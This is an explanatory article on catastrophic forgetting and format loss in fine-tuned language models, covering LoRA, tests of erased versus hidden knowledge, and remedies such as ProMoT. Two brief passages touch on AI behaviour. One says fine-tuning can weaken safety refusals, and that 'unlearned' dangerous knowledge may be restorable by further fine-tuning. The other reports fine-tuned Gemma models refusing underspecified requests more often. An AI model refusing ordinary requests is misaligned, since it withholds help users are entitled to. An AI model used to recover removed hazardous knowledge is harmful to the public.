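# Catastrophic forgetting and format loss in language model fine-tuning

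## Fine-tuning and why a model can seem to forget

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose earlier abilities when it trains on new material. The problem became widely known at the end of the 1980s, in networks so small that even a table of sums was hard for them to learn. It now affects large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because developers rarely release a model straight after its first training. They first fine-tune it, which means training it further on material such as medical text, customer dialogues or worked mathematics, and often find that it has become worse at something it used to do well.

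A model's performance can fall after fine-tuning either because the network has lost the information or because it still contains the information but no longer uses it when prompted.

### What training changes

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". To write a longer text, a program picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The model answers questions the same way. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a question followed by "A:", where the answer is whatever the model predicts after the colon.

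The weights are the numbers inside the network that turn the input text into those probabilities. The leading models have upwards of a trillion of them, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from an AI company. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Language models use the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the text it is

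L = −log p(correct next token),

and training averages this over all the tokens in a batch. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss there is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. For each weight w, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

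w ← w − ε · ∂L/∂w.

The factor ε is the learning rate. A higher learning rate lets the model learn new material in fewer steps, but it also moves the weights further from their old values at each step.

This rule does not protect what the model learned earlier. The loss covers only the text in the current batch, so a step that improves predictions there may improve or worsen predictions on other text. This matters little during pretraining, because the batches come from a huge and varied body of text and most subjects recur. It matters more during fine-tuning, where the data is usually far narrower.

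### The kinds of further training

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token over tens of trillions of tokens, many of them from the web. It learns grammar, facts and some arithmetic because all of these help to predict text.

Continued pretraining applies the pretraining procedure to new text, such as legal documents for a model meant for lawyers. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code for one such model and mathematical web pages for another. Instruction fine-tuning uses the same loss on pairs of prompts and good responses. It teaches the model to answer a question, where a purely pretrained model might continue it with more questions. The datasets are much smaller. Those in the same paper held about 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million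 for mathematics.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from checking whether a mathematical answer is correct, or from human judgements about which of two responses is better. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, someone asks how to embezzle money. One response is a refusal and the other begins to explain how, and training favours the refusal. Much of a model's safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, comes from this late stage.

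Usage of the word "fine-tuning" varies, and some writers keep it for the instruction stage. Here it covers all three.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, which demands a great deal of memory and leaves the developer with a complete new copy of the model for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that has since become standard. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes such a matrix W and trains only a correction to it:

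W′ = W + γBA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Developers choose a small value for r, the rank, often between 8 and 64. The product BA has the same shape as W, but it can change the layer's output along at most r independent directions. The constant γ sets the strength of the correction and is usually a chosen number α divided by r. Training starts with B at zero, so BA is also zero and the model is initially identical to the original.

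A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning may alter all of them. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is under 1% of that total. Hu and colleagues reasoned that the change a model needs for a new task has a low rank even where W itself does not. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, they cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

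A model fine-tuned with LoRA can forget even though its original weights W are frozen. While the correction γBA is in place, every input passes through W + γBA, and a bad correction can spoil an old answer as thoroughly as a change to W. Removing the correction restores the original model. How much LoRA forgets in practice has to be measured. "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" (Biderman et al., 2024) reports that LoRA generally forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less of the new task.

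### Forgetting before language models

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave the classic demonstration in 1989, which French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of research. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within five trials of the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten trials and zero after 15. People also forget old material when they learn new material that competes with it, but in experiments with word pairs they forgot gradually. Roger Ratcliff found the same collapse in networks of other sizes and types.

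McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff attributed the forgetting to the network's use of one set of weights to store everything. This sharing makes such networks useful, because learning one sum also improves the answers to similar ones, but it also means that a step that helps with 2+3 shifts weights on which 1+3 depends. Many early remedies therefore tried to reduce the overlap by making the network represent different items with different units, which usually worsened generalization. In the same period, McRae and Hetherington found that interference disappeared if a network had first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain, since new items then resembled what it had already learned. A pretrained language model is in something like that position, which may be part of the reason that fine-tuning seldom erases its earlier learning as completely as the earlier networks lost their sums.

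Forgetting was hard to measure from the start. The first studies presented each old input and counted the item as lost if any output unit was too far from its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed instead to measure "savings", an idea from Hermann Ebbinghaus's work on human memory, by retraining the network on the old items and seeing how long it took to relearn them. Networks that had failed every item often relearned them very quickly, so they must have kept some of what they had learned. French adds that later work found cases where relearning was not quick, so not all catastrophic forgetting was shallow.

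He also describes the same test in rats. The rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again, and they adjusted to the second change no faster than to the first. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly.

Savings are limited as evidence because retraining shows the network the same items again, so one can infer how much it had retained only from how fast it relearns them. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, avoided this problem two years before McCloskey and Cohen's paper. They trained a network on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings, then on 5 new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones, and finally retrained it on only some of the original 100. Early in that retraining, the pairs they left out improved very nearly as much as those they rehearsed, even when they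 rehearsed just 10 and left out 90.

Because the pairings were random, the 10 rehearsed pairings contained no information about the other 90, so the information that restored the 90 must already have been in the weights. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that each pairing is stored across many weights, and learning the 5 new pairings had moved all of those weights away from their old values. Rehearsing a few old pairings moves the weights back towards those values, which helps every pairing that depended on them.

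They also calculated how large the effect should be, for a simpler network with a single layer of weights and inputs made of zeros and ones. There, a small step of retraining on one random pairing improves another by about a quarter as much as direct retraining would. Suppose 50 of 100 pairings get retraining. Each of the other 50 then receives 50 quarter-shares of help, while each rehearsed pairing receives one full share and 49 quarters:

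(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94.

Items left out of retraining should therefore recover at first about 94% as fast as rehearsed items, and the simulations matched this prediction. The calculation treats the damage as random noise added to the weights, which is less harmful than training that consistently pushes against the old answers. The benefit to the left-out items also shrinks as retraining continues.

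Psychologists had long distinguished between availability, which is whether something is stored in memory, and accessibility, which is whether a person can retrieve it. Koriat (2000) gives the example of an acquaintance's name that you cannot recall at first, but remember later or immediately recognize in a list. The terms come from Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. They read word lists to 929 high-school students, naming each category before the word or words that belonged to it, such as "weapons" before "bomb". Half the students then saw the category names while they wrote down the words they remembered. On the longest list, with 48 words from 48 categories, these students recalled about 20 more words than the others, a gain of 126%. When the students without cues took a second test with the category names, their scores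 rose on all but one of the nine lists, which showed that they had stored words they could not retrieve at first.

A cue can also prompt a correct guess, since someone who reads "weapons" may say "bomb" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for such guessing using norms for free association. Even on the list where the cues made the smallest reliable difference, guessing could explain less than a tenth of that difference.

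### Two readings of one wrong answer

In a hypothetical case, a company fine-tunes a language model on 20,000 exam questions, each with four lettered options and a single letter as the correct response. Before this training, the model answered "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", but now it answers "B", even when the question comes with no options.

Suppose a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice exam questions answers with a letter when asked for the capital of France. That answer scores zero on a geography quiz. The drop in score is measured forgetting, which is any fall after fine-tuning in performance on something the model could do before, whatever the cause. One possible cause is erasure, where the updates have destroyed whatever in the weights connected France with Paris, and the model can recover the fact only by relearning it from data. The other is loss of access, where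 the connection is intact but the model does not use it when asked in the usual way. Because every question in the fine-tuning data was answered with a letter, the model may now treat any question as an exam item and give letters a higher probability than "Paris" as the next token. This is format loss, a loss of access in which the model answers in the wrong form or mistakes the prompt for a different task.

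The answer "B" doesn't show whether the model's knowledge is erased or hidden, because the habit of replying with letters would produce it either way. If letters were ruled out, the next most probable answer might be "Paris" or "Lyon". Both kinds of loss can also occur in the same model. The capital of France may only be hidden, while the capital of a seldom-mentioned country is gone. A loss of access may also look less odd than this one. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* that accuracy at one moment in training cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge, and they cite cases of "spurious forgetting", which brief training on a few old examples reverses.

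The company's next step depends on the cause. If the fact is only hidden, the company may be able to recover it with a prompt that asks for the name of a city, or by mixing a few hundred ordinary questions into the training data. If the fact is gone, the company has to find data that contains it and every other lost fact, most of which nobody will have thought to test. The quiz would also mislead the company if it were choosing between two fine-tuning methods. A method that left the style of answering unchanged would appear to preserve more knowledge than one that changed it, even if both had erased the same amount.

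Whether fine-tuning erases something or only makes it inaccessible also matters for safety. A model that stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data may need only a light repair if the disposition to refuse is still in the weights, but may need its safety training repeated if it is not. Sometimes developers want a model to forget something, such as how to make a weapon. Even if the model then fails every question on the subject, the knowledge may still be in the weights, in which case anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to bring it back.

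## How to test whether knowledge is lost or only hidden

A question counts as forgotten if the model answers it correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards, with the same prompt and scoring rule. The measured amount of forgetting may therefore change if the prompt or the rule changes. A question can count as forgotten because the knowledge was erased, because the model can no longer access it, or because the model guessed right the first time and wrong the second.

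Unlike erasure, loss of access leaves the information in the weights. "The weights" here means those the model computes with, including any LoRA correction.

Researchers cannot tell whether a model contains a fact, such as the capital of France, by inspecting its billions of weights. In practice, they count a fact as present if some procedure that does not supply the fact can get the model to produce it. Finding one such procedure is enough to show that the model had only lost access to the fact. Proving that the fact was erased would require ruling out every possible procedure, including those nobody has tried.

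### Names for the same distinction

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance caused by lost task alignment, meaning that the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to that kind of task. They write performance as the sum of task alignment and underlying knowledge, but a product would fit better, since a model that misidentifies the task scores zero regardless of its knowledge. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, describe much the same loss of access. They use "pseudo forgetting" for cases where the ability is intact but the original instruction no longer activates it.

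Research on image classifiers has a parallel pair of terms. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, distinguish shallow from deep forgetting. Let A(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after the network has trained on tasks up to i. Then

shallow forgetting = A(i, j) − A(j, j),

deep forgetting = A\*(i, j) − A\*(j, j),

where A\* is the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the network's internal representations. A negative number is a loss. By this formula shallow forgetting is the whole fall in the network's answers, so it corresponds to measured forgetting, and the part of it that exceeds deep forgetting is loss of access. Deep forgetting is close to erasure, though it concerns only the last hidden layer and only what a simple classifier can read there. "Behavioural" and "representational" forgetting are other names for this pair. The word "shallow" needs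 some care, because *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) uses it for task alignment that governs only the first few tokens of an answer.

### The argument from recovery

Nearly all the evidence for hidden knowledge has the same structure:

1. The intervention carried no information about the tested items.
2. A model that had never known those items would not have recovered after the same intervention.
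3. This model did recover.
4. So the information was in its weights.

The argument is sound if its premises are true, but in real experiments each of them can fail.

Retraining on the test questions would supply the answers, so researchers retrain on some items and test on others. Zheng and colleagues use invented biographies, retraining on half of the people and testing on the other half, and Hinton and Plaut used random pairs for the same purpose. The facts have to be arbitrary so that learning some gives no clue to the rest, as with the birthdays of invented people. Retraining on half of a set of sums teaches addition, so the model may get the other half right even if it had kept none of its earlier knowledge.

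Prompts can leak answers too, even when they look like gibberish. Sun and colleagues took models trained on a series of tasks and, for each task, sampled 100 questions that the model used to get right and now got wrong. For each question, they ran an automated search for a string of meaningless tokens that would restore the right answer when added to the instruction. The search recovered about 90% or more of the answers, including all of them for Mistral-7B on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But it optimized each string separately to produce either the correct answer or the first fifth of a good explanation. Since MNLI has only three possible answers, a search this powerful could probably find a string that makes the model output "entailment" whether or not that is right. In that case, the answer would come from the string, not from what the model remembers. Running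 the same search with wrong answers as the target would show how serious this problem is.

Their other experiment is more convincing. They gave the model the opening words of a correct explanation and let it continue. Llama2-13B needed 40% of the explanation to regain its old level on MNLI, and Qwen2-0.5B needed 80%. These full recoveries prove little, because Sun and colleagues judge that only the first 20% reveals nothing about the answer. But with that 20%, the models with 7 and 13 billion weights already recovered part of their performance, which is harder to explain if the knowledge was lost.

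A model that never knew the items might also score well after the intervention, by guessing or by learning quickly. On a question with two options, it can score about 50% by guessing, as long as it answers in the right form. To control for this, researchers can apply the same intervention to a model that never trained on the facts. Zheng and colleagues ran their retraining on checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from pretraining onwards, and the earliest of these can serve as such a baseline. Commercial language models have no such baseline, because it is impractical to repeat their pretraining without the facts being tested. This is one reason so many careful experiments use invented facts.

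Finally, a higher score may reflect noise, or correct answers to different questions from the ones the model lost, rather than recovered knowledge. Researchers can rule out most of these cases by scoring only the lost items over several runs. If the intervention changed the weights, they can also test random changes of the same size. If random changes repeatedly restore the answers just as well, the knowledge must still have been in the weights, because random changes contain no information about the answers. However, the researchers' explanation of what had hidden the knowledge would be wrong.

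### What each test can show

The tests differ mainly in how much knowledge the intervention itself could have added. Changing the prompt adds the least, because it leaves the weights alone and researchers can read everything the prompt contains. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found large apparent forgetting in models with extra training on code when they were tested in a chat format. The models were burying their answers in program code, and there was much less forgetting when the prompt included a few worked examples. Such examples must not contain answers to the test questions, and the test can miss hidden knowledge if nobody thinks of the right prompt.

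A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The researcher freezes the network, records its hidden states on labelled examples, and trains the probe to predict the labels from a weighted sum of those numbers. Lanzillotta and colleagues trace the use of probes in studies of forgetting to Murata and colleagues in 2020, followed by Davari and colleagues in 2022 and others. These studies repeatedly found that a probe could still tell old categories apart after the network's own output layer had begun to confuse them.

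Lanzillotta and colleagues measured how this gap depends on replay in image classifiers that learned a dataset in ten successive tasks. Storing and replaying a small share of the old images was enough to keep the old categories separable in the hidden states. Keeping the network's own answers accurate took far more replay, and the gap closed completely only when nearly all the old data was back in training. They argue that many different output layers can classify a few stored images perfectly, but most of these misplace the boundary for the old images that were not stored. Networks that started from a pretrained model showed almost no deep forgetting, even with minimal replay. The same may be true of language models, but the experiments did not include any.

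Their theory also implies that hidden knowledge can fade and eventually be erased if training goes on long enough. Without replay, what remains of an old category lies in directions that the current task does not use. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, which multiplies the category's average representation in those directions by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With their settings for one network, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the remnant would halve in about 69,000 steps.

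A probe can detect information that the model has no way of using. Because the probe is trained separately on labelled examples, it may rely on a pattern in the hidden states that the model's later layers ignore. Success with a probe therefore shows that the information reaches a certain layer, but not whether any prompt could bring it out. The probe may also have learned part of the task itself, so its results need a baseline, such as the same probe on an untrained network. Probes also suit categories with many examples better than single facts. Researchers can sometimes trace an answer through the layers directly. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) describes models fine-tuned to reply "forgot" on request. The correct answer still formed in the layers before the last, and only the final layer replaced it with "forgot".

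Brief retraining changes the model itself, so it can recover knowledge that no prompt would, but it can also teach the model that knowledge anew. It is therefore more important here than in any other test to use test items that don't appear in the retraining data and a baseline model that was never trained on the knowledge. The speed of relearning, or savings, is weaker evidence, but it is more useful when compared with the speed of learning new items of the same kind and difficulty. If the model relearns old capitals no faster than it learns invented ones, it has probably kept little of them. If it relearns them faster, it kept something, but perhaps only a fragment such as the continent.

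A weight edit changes the weights by calculation, without training. Removing a single direction from the fine-tuning update is a good test because that change is unlikely to put thousands of separate answers back into the model. Moving all the weights back towards their old values is a poor test because the old weights contain the knowledge, so the edit may put it back. Deleting a whole LoRA adapter, for example, doesn't show whether the adapted model still had the knowledge.

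Failure on one of these tests does not prove that knowledge was erased, because the prompt may have been wrong, the retraining too short, or the probe too simple. For example, Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of fine-tuned models with those of the original models, which certainly had the old knowledge. For one reasoning model, OpenThinker3-7B, the averaged model often produced a string of repeated words with no final answer. This failure came from the way the weights were combined, so it is not evidence about what either model knew. The case for erasure becomes strong only when several different tests fail and the model relearns the material no faster than a model that never knew it.

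### Why average accuracy misleads

To run any of these tests, you need to know which items the model lost, and an average score doesn't show that. If a model forgets 100 facts and gains 100 others, its average stays the same. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare models question by question. They count a question as forgotten if the model's answer goes from right to wrong, and as gained if it goes from wrong to right.

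Most of their benchmarks are multiple choice, so some of these changes are only lucky guesses that later went wrong. To correct for this, they assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. If its accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). They then estimate the forgetting due to chance as

F(chance) = (1 − a(before))/(k − 1) × (1 − a(after)),

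and subtract it from the raw count. Take a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions with four options, where accuracy falls from 80% to 70% because 150 answers went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. About 67 of the first model's correct answers were lucky, and 30% of 67 is 20. That leaves 130 questions forgotten. The correction for gains is also 20, which leaves 30 gained.

This correction is probably too small on its own assumptions. If the model is still guessing on those 67 questions afterwards, it will get three-quarters of them wrong, not 30%, so luck would account for about 50 of the changes. But real models do not guess afresh each time. The study's results for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, give a rough check on the noise. Further reinforcement learning had barely changed this model, and it showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% gain. Noise of that size could not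 explain most of the other results.

The study compares models before and after some stage of training, using almost 30 such pairs and 12 public benchmarks. The table gives the corrected totals for six pairs as percentages of all questions.

| Starting model and further training | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction tuning | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, continued pretraining on code | 7.6 | 6.2 |
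| Qwen2.5 7B, continued pretraining on mathematics | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, training on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenMath2 mathematics training | 28.8 | 4.2 |

The instruction-tuned Qwen model's average score rose by almost three points, which hides the fact that it now fails about one question in twelve that it used to answer. Losses and gains also vary by subject. In mathematics, forgetting was 4.2% and gains were 19.0%, while in a "culture" category, made up of tasks on sports and film recommendations, forgetting was 16.5% and gains were 5.2%.

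Harmon and colleagues note that their forgetting metric may count knowledge as lost when the test only failed to elicit it, and that many of the measured gains probably reflect better elicitation. Some of the answers they read from models trained on code reasoning gave a number where the test required a letter. The prompts also differed between some of the models. Models without instruction tuning were given worked examples, and on MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, they had to answer without the step-by-step reasoning that the tuned models used. Part of the large gain in mathematics may come from these differences in prompting.

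### Changes in behaviour

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) object to the focus on knowledge. They define forgetting as any systematic change that makes a model worse to use, and sort these changes into three groups. CAN is what the model can do with ideal prompting, such as recalling facts, reasoning and handling other languages. WILL is what it does by default, including how readily and at what length it answers. HOW is how reliably it follows instructions, for example by keeping to a format, calling software tools correctly or remembering commitments from earlier in a conversation.

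One study fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal and medical material, and tested them on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, the multilingual performance of one 80-billion-weight Qwen model fell by 16.4%, even though its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.4% and its score for following instructions rose by 0.7%.

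Instruction fine-tuning caused most of the losses. In the legal experiments, it cut the Llama models' multilingual performance by up to 29.4% and shortened the Gemma models' answers by 39.3%. The Gemma models also became much more likely to refuse requests that left out some detail, and their score on such requests fell by 54.9%. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable, caused much smaller losses. In a comparison with matched training conditions, its average losses stayed below 3%, compared with 12.7% for instruction fine-tuning. Larger models did not consistently lose less than smaller ones.

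Preference training after instruction fine-tuning also undid some of the harm, shrinking the Llama models' loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. The preference data may have taught the models to follow instructions afresh, so this improvement doesn't show that the ability was only hidden. The CAN group is defined by performance under "ideal prompting", but CapTrack measures it with ordinary benchmarks and some added variations, so a drop in CAN may still be a loss of access. CapTrack also records some changes as forgetting, such as shorter answers, that are a loss only for users who liked the long ones. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can be trade-offs.

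### HyperRepair, a hard case

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, report a repair that could be uncovering old knowledge, adding new knowledge, or both. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 12 narrow tasks, one at a time, and then attached a small side network to each result. The side network reads hidden states from several layers of the frozen model and adds a correction just before the output:

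h(repaired) = h + λ(x) · h(side).

The gate λ(x) lies between 0 and 1. It should be near 1 for general questions and near 0 for the fine-tuning task, so that the model keeps its new skill. A second network learns to generate these repairs from a "fingerprint" of how fine-tuning has shifted a model's hidden states on 150 general prompts. Tang and colleagues trained this network on models from nine of the tasks and tested it on models from the other three. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of their performance on the new tasks.

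In mathematics, the repair seems to have restored access to knowledge the model still had. Qwen2.5-7B originally scored 39.3 on MATH, a set of competition problems. It scored zero after fine-tuning on SNIPS, a task of sorting voice assistant requests into seven types, and the repair brought it back to 35.8. The side network has about 9.6 million weights, 0.13% as many as the model, and seems too small to have learned to solve competition problems by itself. The frozen model probably still had most of the ability.

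But the repair training included relevant information. Both networks trained on labelled examples for the same 15 benchmarks, including 7,466 for MATH and 21,752 for MMLU. The test questions were separate, but practice on some benchmark questions helps with others, unlike practice on arbitrary facts such as invented birthdays. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the original Qwen model scored 51.4, and the model fine-tuned on DROP, a reading task with some arithmetic, scored 70.4 after repair. That is 19 points above the original, so the repair did more than restore earlier performance. The extra points may still reflect old knowledge if the original model knew more science than its score showed, but in that case the model learned how to take the test from the side network.

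Another of their experiments suggests the same thing. When every model received the same repair, with no fingerprint, the Qwen models' average general score was only 2.24 points lower than with fingerprints. Repair with fingerprints had raised that average from about 54 to 61, so the shared repair delivered roughly five of the seven points. Either narrow fine-tuning does much the same damage whatever the task, or a good part of the repair is general practice for the benchmarks. The overall figure of 93.4% is also an average, which can hide large losses on individual benchmarks. The repaired SNIPS model scored 23.2 on MBPP, a programming benchmark, compared with 63.8 originally, and gains above the original level on other benchmarks offset part of that shortfall.

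The natural control is to train the same kind of side network on the original, undamaged model. If that model's ARC-Challenge score also rose to about 70, the rise in the repaired model would not be evidence of recovery. If its MATH score stayed near 39, that would suggest the repair had mostly restored the model's original ability. Another check would be to exclude one benchmark from the repair's training and see whether performance on it still recovered.

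## Format loss, which a different prompt can undo

HyperRepair needs an extra network and thousands of training examples. Format loss can be much easier to fix, because the model still has the ability and only answers in the wrong form or mistakes the prompt for a different task. For example, Sun and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks, and when they asked one of them whether a sentence followed from another, it replied "Health and Wellness", a label from a topic-sorting task in the same series.

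### How a model infers its task

A prompt seldom spells out its task completely, so the model has to infer from the wording what kind of answer should follow. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan used this to explain forgetting. Their "task inference" hypothesis is that fine-tuning biases a model towards its newly learned abilities without removing the older ones. They tested it on synthetic data with small transformers.

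Sun and colleagues express a similar idea as a sum over the model's abilities. Slightly adapted, it is

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | task, prompt),

where the sum runs over all the tasks the prompt might pose. Erasure lowers the second factor, because the model no longer knows the answer even when it has the right task. Format loss lowers the first factor for the right task.

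The model fine-tuned on exam questions in the earlier example answered "B" when asked for the capital of France. Suppose the prompt could call for only two tasks, naming the answer or picking a letter. By Bayes' rule, the odds of naming rather than picking a letter are the prior odds multiplied by the weight of the prompt. The prior odds reflect how common each task was in training. The weight is how many times as common such a prompt is in naming tasks as in letter tasks, which might be 20 for a question without options. Suppose also that the model says "Paris" in 95% of the cases where it names an answer, both before and after fine-tuning. The calculation below uses invented numbers for the rest.

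| Situation | Prior odds, naming to letters | Weight of prompt | Probability of naming | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, plain question | 9 to 1 | 20 | 99.4% | 94% |
| After fine-tuning, plain question | 1 to 999 | 20 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| After fine-tuning, "write the city's name in full" | 1 to 999 | 20,000 | 95% | 90% |

In the second row, the model gives 98% of its probability to the letter task, so at least one of the four letters gets over 24%, far more than "Paris". The model's knowledge of France is intact, and a prompt that looks very unlike the exam questions brings the answer back. If fine-tuning had erased the fact, so that the model said "Paris" only 5% of the time even when doing the naming task, no prompt of this kind could raise the probability above 5%.

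Experiments with linear regression support the premise that transformers infer tasks in roughly this way. Each prompt contains pairs (x, y), where y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and the model has to predict y for a new x. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the pairs. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) describes a transformer trained on a mixture of two families of such problems, one of them "sparse", meaning most weights are zero. On sparse prompts, it performed about as well as a transformer trained only on sparse problems. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer's predictions closely tracked the exact mixture formula. After a few pairs, it did nearly as well as a method that was given the family in advance, though it needed more pairs when the data was noisier.

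For regression, the formula averages the rules' predictions, weighted by each rule's probability. Suppose there are only two possible rules, y = x and y = −x. For x = 3, a model that assigns the first rule a 90% probability predicts 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−3) = 2.4. If fine-tuning cuts that probability to 10%, the prediction becomes −2.4, even though the model can still apply both rules perfectly.

Neither of the two regression papers tests fine-tuning in these experiments, so they don't show what it changes. It might shift only the prior odds, or it might also weaken the model's response to the prompt. Sun and colleagues found signs of this weakening using attribution scores, which estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Their models generally relied less on the instruction when writing wrong explanations than when writing correct ones. The weight of the explicit prompt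 in the table might therefore fall from 20,000 to something much smaller, and then rewording would no longer help.

### Format specialization

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuning a model on one answer format made it lose others within a few hundred steps. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion weights, on RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model had to answer "True" if one sentence followed from the other and "False" if it didn't. They also tested it on trivia questions, each preceded by one worked example. By step 300, it answered 90% of them with "True" or "False". By step 500, it gave those answers to more than 99% of requests to translate English into German.

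They call this format specialization, where "format" means whatever the fine-tuning sequences have in common, including their language, length, style and punctuation. The model ended near zero on six of the eight evaluation tasks, including TriviaQA, where its score fell from 17.6% to 0.15%. The other two tasks had the same kind of short labels as RTE, and on one of them, CB, accuracy rose from 46% to 73%.

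To find out when the model learned the format, Wang and colleagues shuffled the RTE labels at random. A model trained on the shuffled data can learn to answer "True" or "False", but not when to give each answer. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients from the shuffled and real data, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The similarity was close to 1 at the first step, so the model was learning almost nothing from the real data except the format. By step 400 it had dropped to about 0.2. The trivia score had already collapsed by then, so the meaning of the RTE sentences is unlikely to have overwritten the trivia.

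Their remedy, ProMoT, puts the format in a removable "soft prompt", a short series of vectors placed before the input that need not correspond to any words. They first train the soft prompt with the model frozen, then freeze the soft prompt and train the model with it attached. Because the soft prompt already supplies the format, the second stage is less likely to teach it to the model. For a task with another format, the user removes the soft prompt. The resulting model scored 17.6% on TriviaQA, the same as before fine-tuning, and 92.8% on RTE, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning. Training the soft prompt and the model together in one stage gave only 0.75% on TriviaQA.

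In a second experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on English-to-French translation lowered the model's English-to-German score with four worked examples from 8.8 to 0.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Fine-tuning with ProMoT raised the score from 8.8 to 15.6. Training on French evidently improved the model's translation into German, but only if the training did not also teach it to always write French.

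ProMoT shows that a model can learn to judge RTE pairs without losing its trivia knowledge. But it prevents the loss rather than reversing it, so it can't show that the ordinarily fine-tuned model retained that knowledge.

### When examples in the prompt fail

If fine-tuning only shifted the prior odds, worked examples in the prompt should be a good remedy. In the France calculation, suppose each example of a question answered with a name multiplies the odds of naming by 20. Three examples would multiply the odds by 8,000 and raise the probability of naming to over 99%. Harmon and colleagues did find that a few examples removed much of the apparent forgetting in models trained on code.

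But the mT5 model replied "True" or "False" even with worked examples in its prompts. With four examples instead of one, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its trivia score from 19% to 0.11%. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for four chat models fine-tuned on three series of language tasks. After a series of classification tasks, Llama2-7b-chat's average score on tests of general abilities fell from 42.2 to 37.7 without examples and from 46.6 to 27.0 with five, so examples that had helped the original model now made its answers worse. In all 12 combinations of model and series, the loss was larger with examples than without.

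Fine-tuning had probably both shifted the model's prior and damaged its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, known as in-context learning. If the prior had shifted too far for five examples to outweigh it, that could explain why the examples stopped helping, but not why they did harm. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses how fine-tuning can damage in-context learning in a simplified transformer. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, has some matrices that determine which positions it draws from and a value matrix that determines what it takes from them. The paper shows that fine-tuning all of these matrices for prompts without examples can harm in-context learning, while training only the value matrix improves answers without examples and leaves in-context learning intact.

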